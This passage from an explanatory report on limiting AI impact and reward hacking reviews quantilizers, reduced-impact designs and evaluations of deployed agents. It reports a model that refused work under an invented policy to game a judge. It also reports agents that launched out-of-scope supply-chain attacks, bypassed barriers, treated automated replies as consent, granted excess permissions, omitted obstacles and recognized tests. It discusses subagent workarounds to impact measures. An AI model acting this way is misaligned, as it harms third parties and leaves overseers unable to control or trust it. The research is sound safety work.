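true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.75. If the agent needs a χ² of 9 for the same proxy gain, the guaranteed true gain falls to zero. A designer can measure everything in the formula except r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

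Laidlaw and colleagues compared the limits in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was average speed. An agent with no limit learned to have self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better):

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
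|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Having no limit led to collapse, which every limit prevented. In the insulin test, limiting only actions did not improve on the base policy, while limiting both states and actions removed about a third of the loss. A KL limit on states and actions did nearly as well, at −48.9, so most of the improvement came from including states.

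The limits also restricted how well the agents could perform. In the pandemic test, an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any agent that had to stay near the base policy. The researchers chose the strength of each limit using the true reward, which a real designer can't do.

A chatbot's whole answer counts as a single decision, so limiting its actions is equivalent to limiting its states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition of a correlated proxy.

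### Repairing best-of-n

More recent work confirms that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such methods, and offers a procedure for finding the setting where it peaks.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the best choice of n can give optimal results, but only if no good answer is too rare under the base policy. They also prove a limit on every method that relies on an imperfect reward model. Let C be the average factor by which an ideal policy makes its answers more likely than the base policy does, and let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers. In the worst case, any such method falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the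 shortfall is at least 0.1, no matter how much computing power the method uses.

Their method adds a χ² penalty when it selects among the answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose with n and then fell, while theirs didn't fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a similar aim and subtracts points from answers that look unlike the model's usual ones.

A simpler fix is to choose among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. Each answer is still at most n times as likely as before, because that bound holds for any way of choosing among n attempts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, with n = 75. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, a benefit the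 paper calls modest, but no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every kind of scoring error.

### What current training does with the KL term

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a base policy. Many researchers now weaken the penalty or leave it out, especially when they train models to reason about problems whose answers a program can check.

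In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 41.5% on five mathematics tests before training, 53.4% after training with the KL penalty, and 54.0% after training without it. *APO* (2025) found a larger difference in models that work with both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse as it forgot what it had known, and it did worse on general tests. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where models learn from their own confidence instead of checked answers, a weak penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced one small model's tendency to collapse during training. In these studies, the KL penalty mainly keeps training stable and preserves existing skills.

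Some training keeps the penalty but moves the reference point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly replaces the reference model with the current one. The penalty then prevents sudden changes but doesn't limit the total change. Gao and colleagues assumed that the square roots of the KL divergences add up over repeated rounds of training. On that assumption, ten rounds of 1 nat each would put a model 100 nats from where it started.

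The most direct recent test of whether the penalty prevents exploitation of a flawed score is Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A large model served as the gold judge, smaller judges learned from its ratings, and a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on the smaller judges' scores. The researchers trained the model with a judge that scored without reasoning first, both without a penalty and at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The model exploited the judge in a similar way every time, and its gold score fell. They left the penalty out of their other training runs because it hadn't improved results.

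A gold judge can miss the failure it is supposed to measure. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem because models trained with them also got high scores from the gold judge, but these models had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay on good habits, one model refused, invented a policy that forbade essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response a high score. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, this strategy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, scored 85.2%.

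These studies used fairly small models, so they don't show how developers of the largest models set the penalty. They show that a research team can remove the penalty without any visible loss on the tests the team cares about, so the penalty is an unreliable safeguard even where it would have helped.

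## Can a tightly limited agent still bring about something large?

A limit that doesn't distinguish good results from bad ones also rules out large good results, such as the one-in-a-million cancer cure that a quantilizer almost never proposes. Several designs keep a strict limit but make an exception for the result the designer wants.

### Limiting only part of what the agent does

Taylor's paper on quantilizers includes a version called *targeted-impact quantilization*. According to MIRI, the designer specifies a restricted domain where the agent must have low impact, but doesn't require low impact overall. This is meant to gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

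One way to reconstruct the idea from this description starts with the ordinary quantilizer's condition, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a. Let z be the part of an action's results that falls inside the chosen domain. The targeted version would require only that

Q(z) ≤ p(z)/q for every z,

where Q(z) and p(z) add up the probabilities of all the actions that lead to z. Any hidden cost that depends only on z then rises by at most a factor of 1/q. Among actions with the same z, the agent can simply take the one with the highest proxy utility.

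Suppose 99% of the research plans people would propose use ordinary materials and 1% use dangerous live viruses. Only one plan in a million is the cure, and it uses ordinary materials. With q = 0.1, an ordinary quantilizer proposes the cure at most once in 100,000 attempts. If the domain covers only the materials, the targeted version can propose the cure every time, because ordinary materials were already the usual choice. The targeted version can use the viruses in at most 10% of attempts, even if a plan with viruses scores highest.

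This reconstruction assumes that everything that could go wrong depends on z. If the drug causes birth defects and the domain covers only materials, the agent may choose that drug every time. The agent also has to predict z for each plan. It becomes an ordinary quantilizer if the domain covers everything about an action, and a maximizer if the domain is empty.

Jermyn says in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that Taylor's section on targeted impact ends with the same condition as the section before it, so he can't see where the improvement comes from. He is right to be confused if the condition applies to individual actions in both sections. Capping Q(a)/p(a) for every action also caps Q(z)/p(z) for every z, so the agent would satisfy the targeted guarantee, but it would still be an ordinary quantilizer, no more likely to propose the cure. The design makes the agent more powerful only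 if the cap applies to z alone. Even then, Jermyn's complaint that more power brings more danger still holds for everything outside the domain.

### Splitting the task between two AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein look for a way to get a large result without exempting anything. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. An AI with a strict penalty on total change won't aim the laser, because saving the planet is an enormous change.

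They therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which has a small chance of never being switched on. Alice gives the laser's x-coordinate and Bob gives its y-coordinate. Alice's goal, including the impact penalty, counts only the worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses anyway, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob's goal likewise counts only the worlds where Alice is off. If each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of not starting, both coordinates arrive and the laser hits in all but about two cases in a million.

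This doesn't require deceiving either AI. Alice can be nearly certain that Bob is on, but what happens in worlds where Bob is on doesn't affect Alice's score. The penalty still applies to everything else Alice might do. For example, it discourages escaping from the box and taking over the world, because that would be a large change whether or not Bob was on.

Bob must be the only possible source of the y-coordinate. If an astronomer might also work it out, Alice's x-coordinate could save the planet even with Bob off, and the penalty would give Alice an incentive to give a wrong answer.

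The impact penalty can also miss delayed harm. In the worlds that Alice's goal counts, the asteroid probably hits. If Alice started a fraud that would ruin its victims years later, the penalty would barely increase, because in those worlds the asteroid would have ruined them first. In the actual world the laser works, so the fraud would still ruin them.

Kosoy raised a different objection in a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the designers have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe system that only solves the mathematical problem. If they don't, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and it could pursue a "correct x-coordinate" by exploiting some unintended way of influencing the world. The first point seems right for aiming a laser, since people understand the physics well. The second is less decisive,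 because the penalty would still catch an unintended influence that was large with Bob off.

### Exempting the answer

A more direct method is to leave the AI's answer out of the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that the AI sends a message O, and that a backup system sends a random message if the AI is off. Any message is then possible in both cases. Using their long list of variables, they compare worlds with the same message:

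D = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

If the message contains a formula for a cancer drug, the comparison is with a world where the random system happened to print the same formula. People make the drug in both worlds, so curing cancer adds nothing to D. If the AI also takes over computers outside its box, that happens only in the world where the AI is on, so D goes up.

There is no limit on how harmful the message itself can be. A formula for a poison, or an argument that persuades readers to build a more dangerous AI, would have the same effects if it had appeared by chance. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore call this an "unsafe output channel". The channel confines the danger to the message, which people can examine before acting on it, but it doesn't help them judge the message.

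Their next proposal exempts a result, rather than a message, from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector makes the recommendation if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the designers later make an announcement, A, that the advice was good. The penalty then compares the world where the AI is on and A happens with the world where the AI is off and A happens by luck.

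The random selector would succeed about once in a thousand tries, whereas an AI that could predict the market would succeed almost every time. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that people might have achieved anyway. A quantilizer choosing among the same stocks with q = 0.001 could do the same, since every stock has a base probability of 0.001.

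The designers exempt the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. Telling an AI to produce the announcement would be dangerous, because it could force or trick them into making it. Here, the announcement only identifies the lucky worlds that the actual world has to resemble. Without the AI there to interfere, an announcement of success is good evidence of success.

However, those lucky worlds need to be reasonably normal. One stock out of a thousand always does best, so picking it by luck requires nothing strange. But a random selector is so unlikely to print a working cancer cure that, in worlds where it seemed to have done so, an experimental error or a hoax might be a likelier explanation than a real cure. Resembling those worlds would give little reassurance. The method is therefore better suited to choosing among options people already have than to inventing something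 new.

### Asking operators about the large effects

Yudkowsky suggested that operators approve a few consequences of a task while the AI minimizes all others, which also exempts the intended result. He separately proposed using an impact measure to sort all of a plan's effects by size, so that operators could see the large ones before the AI acts.

The measure would have to catch every effect that people would consider large, but it wouldn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones. Reporting a harmless effect takes some of the operators' time, whereas penalizing it could make the AI drop a good plan. For the pink cars, the report should include both the owners noticing the color and the paint continuing to replicate. The operators could accept the first effect and reject the plan because of the second.

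If the AI also minimizes the remaining effects, the designers have to remove the approved effect from the measure before the AI compares plans. Yudkowsky considered an AI that carries out one step in a plan to prevent a catastrophe affecting many galaxies. Success would change the future so much that other effects would hardly affect the measure, and an AI penalized for that change might choose a version of the plan less likely to work. Relative reachability has the same weakness on a small scale, because each object broken for the task lowers the penalty for breaking the next.

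An AI that handles one task after another could lower its penalty by influencing its operators to assign easier tasks or approve more consequences. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to have no preference about what they approve. He also described plans that people can abort partway through, where the unfinished plan and the abort together have little impact. For example, nanomachines that paint cars could carry a self-destruct switch. This would help if the operators noticed a mistake after approving a plan but before it caused harm.

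### Two agents that both count as harmless

The laser works because neither AI's measured impact includes what they achieve together. A disaster can go unmeasured for the same reason, as when two AIs would each finish a destructive job if the other failed.

The patch that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is to make each AI indifferent to the other's existence. If that means counting only the worlds where the other is off, as in the laser design, it catches the two backups, because each would then be responsible for the whole job. But it misses two AIs that each supply half the instructions for a weapon, for the same reason that it permits the laser:

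| What the AIs do | One AI's impact if the other is on | One AI's impact if the other is off | Joint impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the whole job | almost none | large | large |
| Both are needed | large | almost none | large |

Comparing the actual world with one where neither AI runs would reveal both kinds of disaster. It would also count the asteroid's deflection as a change, so the designers would have to exempt that result explicitly.

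An agent might also create this situation itself. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent builds a backup during its first task. The backup hardly changes the outcome of that task, but from then on, each agent can count itself as replaceable. The designers could make the first agent account for how the backup will affect later measurements. But the agent would then be minimizing its impact across tasks, which could give it a reason to control the weather now so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

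Naiff and Goel say that a measure based on the state of the world gives the same result whether an agent acts itself or through a subagent. This is true if the baseline is a world where the agent never ran, because the subagent doesn't exist there either. Under a stepwise baseline, the subagent is part of the baseline as soon as it exists, so its later actions can happen in both the baseline and the actual world.

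Naiff and Goel report a 2020 result by Armstrong on penalties meant to limit an agent's power. An agent can get around a penalty for gaining abilities by building a subagent, but this doesn't work against a penalty for losing them. The subagent must be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities would count as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could instead persuade a person to do the work.

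### A subagent that is safe only under the assumption

Alice and Bob also have to stay in their boxes. If they were robots that could move around, each would see that the other was on, even though its goal counted only worlds where the other was off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent complicated explanations for this, and the robots' behavior would probably become undefined.

Alice could stay in the box and design a robot to aim the laser. But Alice's goal only requires the robot to be safe when Bob is off. Alice has no particular reason to build a robot that is harmless when Bob is off and starts a nuclear war when Bob is on, but the penalty doesn't rule one out.

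One proposed fix adds a third part to Alice's goal. A hypothetical superintelligent observer who studied Alice's output must be unable to tell that it matters to the output whether Bob is on or off. A robot built from such output should behave the same way in both cases, so a robot that was safe with Bob off would probably be safe with Bob on. But to apply this test, Alice would have to reliably predict what such an observer could find.

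Armstrong tried a more precise repair in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. Alice has to define the robot's goal using yes-or-no categories that don't secretly depend on Bob. "Nuclear war" is acceptable, but "exactly one of these is true: there is a nuclear war, or Bob is on" is not. To tell such categories apart, Armstrong looks at how the link between a category Z and the event B, that Bob is on, changes with the evidence E. He wants categories that minimize the variance of

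log [P(B and Z | E) · P(not B and not Z | E) / (P(B and not Z | E) · P(not B and Z | E))].

The fraction is an odds ratio, which measures how strongly B and Z are associated. If war and Bob are unrelated, the logarithm for "nuclear war" is always 0. For the artificial category, it is 2 ln((1 − w)/w), where w is the probability of war. News that raises w from 1% to 50% would lower this logarithm from about 9.2 to 0, so its variance is high and the category fails the test.

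Armstrong also requires that turning Bob on changes the probability of any combination of category values by no more than a factor of 100. Otherwise, a situation too rare to matter when Alice designed the robot could become common. The presence of Bob's robot fails this requirement, because Alice's robot would almost never see it if Bob were off. Alice therefore can't include the presence of Bob's robot in her robot's goal, and her robot has no reason to change its behavior when it sees Bob's. The asteroid strike meets the requirement, because in this version the laser reduces its probability only about tenfold.

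If Alice can't find suitable categories, it does nothing, which Armstrong considers a graceful failure. If a category depends on Bob in a way the tests miss, the robot's behavior is again undefined.

A commenter found a possible way around the tests. Without mentioning Bob, Alice could tell the robot to build a program with some fixed source code that would do something drastic only if Bob was on. Armstrong answered that if the program would start a nuclear war, a later war would be evidence of the program only if Bob was on, so the category would fail. The commenter replied that "the correct coordinate" would fail for the same reason, since a destroyed asteroid is evidence of a correct coordinate only if the other AI was on.

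Armstrong agreed that the destroyed asteroid couldn't serve as a category, though the asteroid hitting Earth still could. He concluded that the real protection was the limit on changes in probability, and that allowing a hundredfold increase is not safe for something like nuclear war, because a 0.5% chance of war could rise to 50%. He therefore suggested limiting changes to a factor of about 2, with an exemption for the announcement that the asteroid had missed.

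With that exemption, a single AI could aim the laser, so the design no longer needs two AIs that each ignore the other. The penalty would compare the result with a world where the asteroid missed by luck. This is the probability pump again, and it works only if a lucky miss is reasonably likely. The original two-AI laser design works only for sealed AIs that each give one answer to a problem whose parts are useless separately.

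The designs that explicitly exempt a result are more promising, because they don't depend on an agent overlooking what it helps to achieve. Of these, showing operators the large effects seems the most widely useful, since it can work for an agent that acts in the world and for a result that would never happen by luck. It still requires a measure that detects every large effect, including those of subagents, and operators who can recognize a harmful one.

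## What limits do today's AI agents work under, and do they keep to them?

AI companies now sell agents that edit code, make purchases and send messages, and some of these agents must show people their plans and ask for approval before acting. No developer is known to have built a formal impact penalty, with a baseline and a deviation measure, into a product. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested one on language-model agents, but only as research. Products instead rely on a mix of software barriers, written rules and training.

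### The limits on a deployed agent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes several limits. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. A second model, Auto-review, checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. A written confirmation policy tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI also trains the model to stay within the *scope* of its task, the actions the user has authorized.

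| Limit | What it restricts | Kind of limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Any effect beyond its boundary | Total change outside the boundary | Software |
| Auto-review | Unsafe commands outside the sandbox | Mainly side effects | A second model |
| Confirmation policy | Purchases, certain messages and other consequential acts without approval | Side effects | The agent's judgment, then the user's |
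| Task scope | Actions the user didn't authorize | Side effects | The agent's judgment |
| Monitoring | Misaligned behavior during tool use | Mainly side effects | Another model, and people who can stop the work |

Most of these limits don't restrict the size of the intended effect. If a user asks Codex to rewrite an entire program, the rewrite is within scope however much it changes. The sandbox blocks effects outside its boundary, whether or not the user requested them, but the agent can change anything inside it.

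The sandbox also works whatever the agent concludes about its task, as long as the software has no gaps. Software doesn't enforce the limit on scope in this way, so that limit depends on the agent's judgment. Confirmation depends partly on the agent's judgment, because the user decides whether to approve an act but is asked only if the agent recognizes that the act needs approval.

OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up. This resembles the penalty that Saisubramanian and colleagues' agents learned from human feedback, since both depend on a judgment that an action was wrong, not on how much the action changed. Tests of OpenAI's agents therefore give some evidence about how well a model can learn what people didn't ask for, but no direct evidence about relative reachability, AUP or any other formula for D.

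### How researchers count unrequested actions

Most tests of coding agents check only whether the agent did the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can still get full marks if it destroys a company's production credentials along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) keeps each task's usual correctness test and adds a program that checks for a particular harm. It measures how often an agent succeeds at the task and causes the harm in the same run.

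Other benchmarks from 2026 check for side effects in different ways. According to *VeriHarm-Bench*, OverEager-Bench examines the agent's actions, while SABER examines changes to its workspace. UnderSpecBench gives the agent incomplete instructions for managing computer systems and uses hand-written checks to see whether it went too far. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether an agent completes its task by interfering with useful work already running on the same machine. It cites Amodei and colleagues' account of side effects as a forerunner.

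These designs repeat choices from the gridworlds. SABER needs something like a deviation measure, and the program already running in *ClashBench* corresponds to the vase. But a harm check written for one task catches only the harm its author had in mind, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent avoids damage nobody anticipated.

### Does it help to state the limit?

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment with 500 scenarios, four agent products and six underlying models, about 7,500 runs in total. All the tasks were harmless and authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

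The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence about scope rather than working out the boundaries from the task. That is plausible, but some of the 17.1% may be cases where reasonable people would disagree about what the task allowed. Either way, the result matters in practice because users often don't spell out the scope. The survey also reports substantially lower rates for OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than for more permissive products such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

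In OpenAI's own tests, agents similarly tried to get around a barrier less often when it was explicit. In one test, Auto-review had just rejected a command and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent met a less explicit barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tests also differed in other ways, and the stakes in the second were mostly low, so the clearer barrier may not explain the whole difference.

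OpenAI attributes misaligned behavior in coding mainly to overeagerness and to the assumption that anything is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. Zhang and colleagues' robot makes the opposite assumption and asks first, but it needs a complete list of the features it might change, which a coding agent doesn't have for a company's computers.

The confirmation policy is a looser version of that design. OpenAI tested it in realistic workplace applications, using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the agents produced each kind of bad outcome:

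| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
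| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which already did much better than Sol without it. Most of Astra's remaining failures occurred despite the instruction to ask.

Destruction, the kind of side effect the vase represents, was one of the rarest outcomes. Leaks and unauthorized purchases were much more common. Sending a customer list to the wrong person leaves every file intact, so a deviation measure would miss the leak unless its description of the world included what each person knows. Including that knowledge is what caused trouble in the pink-car example. However, these figures don't measure severity, and one deleted database may do more harm than many misdirected emails.

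### Out-of-scope attacks in security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill. According to Axios's *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts a model as cheating if it pursues the goal by doing something the instructions forbid or something outside the scope of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

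Some of this behavior has affected real people. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks. CyberScoop reports that two of the models took a total of 19 malicious actions in 10 of those runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block harmful cyber activity. These choices left little except the models' own judgment to keep them within scope. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

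AISI later tested OpenAI's models for similar behavior in a simulation. The agent has to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the results of all the agent's actions, so it can't reach any real system. AISI tests whether the agent will carry out a *supply-chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people use) on a target outside the challenge.

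GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI built to stop this activity, so the figures measure the models' own restraint, not how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use.

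Stating the limit helped here too. OpenAI reports AISI's finding that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% doesn't match the 29.2% that AISI published later in the month, so comparisons within each set of results are more reliable than either rate on its own.

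In a group of runs chosen as especially likely to lead to out-of-scope behavior, Astra's written reasoning always considered scope, so the attacks didn't happen through oversight. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). A confirmation rule gives little protection if the agent can treat an automated reply as consent.

Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

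Astra did worse than Sol by a factor of more than four in AISI's simulation, but Sol did worse in OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier target in a nearby system that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target its test, and cautions that a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

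The reversal suggests that training can teach restraint in some situations without teaching it in others that seem closely related. A reliable impact cap would be valuable because it would also apply in unfamiliar situations, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one for an agent on the open internet. The attacks in these tests depended on deceiving people and exploiting software, and a deviation measure would have to detect those effects before they spread.

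### How often agents overstep in ordinary work

Tests designed to provoke failures can't show how common those failures are. To estimate this for coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the results of their actions, and a monitoring model rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

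Astra received 34 flags at level 3, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one per 740. Neither received a flag at level 4, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common, occurring in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

In one of Astra's level-3 cases, the user wanted an automated helper to check for failing code tests every hour and fix them. Astra gave the helper every permission available on the services it was connected to and turned off approval for individual actions. The immediate change was small, but the helper could now do much more than its job required. A measure of power fits this case better than a measure of damage, although Astra gave the power to a second agent, which is one of the known ways around such measures.

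The simulation's results are uncertain partly because Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this didn't remove Astra's advantage, but that check can't detect unstated awareness. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found remarks about being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

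### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. The press reports give no measured rates, so they don't show how far short of the bar it fell.

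According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Designers of impact penalties face a similar trade-off when they choose λ, but they can increase λ directly, whereas OpenAI has to shift the balance through training and then test the result.

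In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those involving agents, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the evaluations become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't settle that, but they do show that the new model's measured restraint was roughly level with its predecessor's.

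Meanwhile, OpenAI had tightened its outside barriers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that after an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run in September, the company temporarily stopped training its most capable systems and resumed only once it had cut off their internet access. This rule limits total change outside the training environment, since it blocks harmless web searches as well as attacks and doesn't require the model to tell them apart.

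## Should designers permit large intended effects?

A cap on total change blocks useful actions along with harmful ones, as a ban on internet access does. Whether a designer should accept that loss depends on how much they can trust the written goal, the measure of change and the people who supervise the agent.

### What a tight cap would prevent

Much of the work people want from capable AI would change the world a lot. A cure for a common cancer would change how long millions of people live, what they die of and what hospitals do. A cap on total change tight enough to prevent every disaster would probably rule out the cure too, and an agent that can do only small things may not be worth building.

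A commenter asked Turner whether avoiding side effects could work for tasks like "make money" or "win this war", which always have many side effects. Another researcher suggested that the AI list the main effects of its plan besides the goal, such as selling a product and leaving the buyers with less money. A scoring rule would check whether those effects seem acceptable, and a further check would look for later consequences that the listed effects don't account for. The researcher thought "win this war" was a poor goal because much of its meaning is psychological and social, and preferred specific military objectives.

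The commenter doubted that anyone could write the scoring rule. People want an AI to make money by inventing and selling useful gadgets. They don't want it to hack a bank, run a Ponzi scheme, sell a terrorist the design for a biological weapon or sell gadgets that may catch fire. A rule that gets all these cases right looks like a full account of what people want. The researcher replied that the rule could be more cautious and stop the AI from either causing or preventing some event. This would keep the AI out of matters unrelated to its task, but it wouldn't distinguish a safe gadget from a fire hazard.

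Competition is another reason to permit large effects. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that a low-impact AI could compete with AIs that have no impact penalty. If careful developers sell only agents that do small things, customers with large tasks will go to less careful developers. A cap adopted by one company may therefore achieve little, but that doesn't make large effects safe. The same argument counts against any safeguard that makes a product less useful, and it doesn't apply if a law or an agreement binds every developer.

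Yudkowsky argues more specifically that the first developer of a superhuman AI must be able to use it for a *pivotal act*, a single act that drastically improves humanity's chances. He thinks this is necessary because he expects other developers to follow soon, and one of them to destroy the world unless somebody stops them. If people could perform such an act without superintelligence, he says, they could do it now. He would accept an AI that could carry out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

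*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's point that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", one that would protect the world but need only a weak and therefore safe AI. But it argues that many institutions could together bring about the same outcome without any one of them performing a pivotal act. This would require solving many coordination problems, but it would create less dangerous relations between AI companies and armed forces than one company's plan to do everything itself.

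Yudkowsky's requirement applies only if other developers are about to build a fatal AI and nothing short of a superhuman AI can stop them. It also assumes that the people giving the orders are trustworthy. One proposed command for such an AI is to give its user the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible. Whoever gave that command would gain enormous power, and a limit on side effects wouldn't restrict that power, because it is the intended effect.

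### What a cap protects against

A cap on total change can limit the damage even when the designer gave the agent the wrong goal. In the 2018 post that introduced attainable utility preservation, Turner hoped that a safe impact measure would make even highly intelligent unaligned agents do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". An agent with the right goal would also do smaller things, but still good ones.

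Turner also expected a capped agent to avoid many small harms. People would switch off an agent they caught misbehaving, and Turner's measure counts a change in the agent's chance of being switched off as impact. The agent would therefore cause harm only when it was almost sure that nobody would find out. This gives people some protection, but only where they can check the results.

The possibility that the goal is wrong doesn't alone justify a small cap. Suppose a new treatment has a 90% chance of curing everyone who receives it and a 10% chance of harming them all, and that one harm cancels out one cure. The expected benefit is 9 − 1 = 8 cures from treating 10 patients and 90 − 10 = 80 from treating 100. If harm grows in proportion to benefit, and the goal is more likely to be right than wrong, the larger plan is better.

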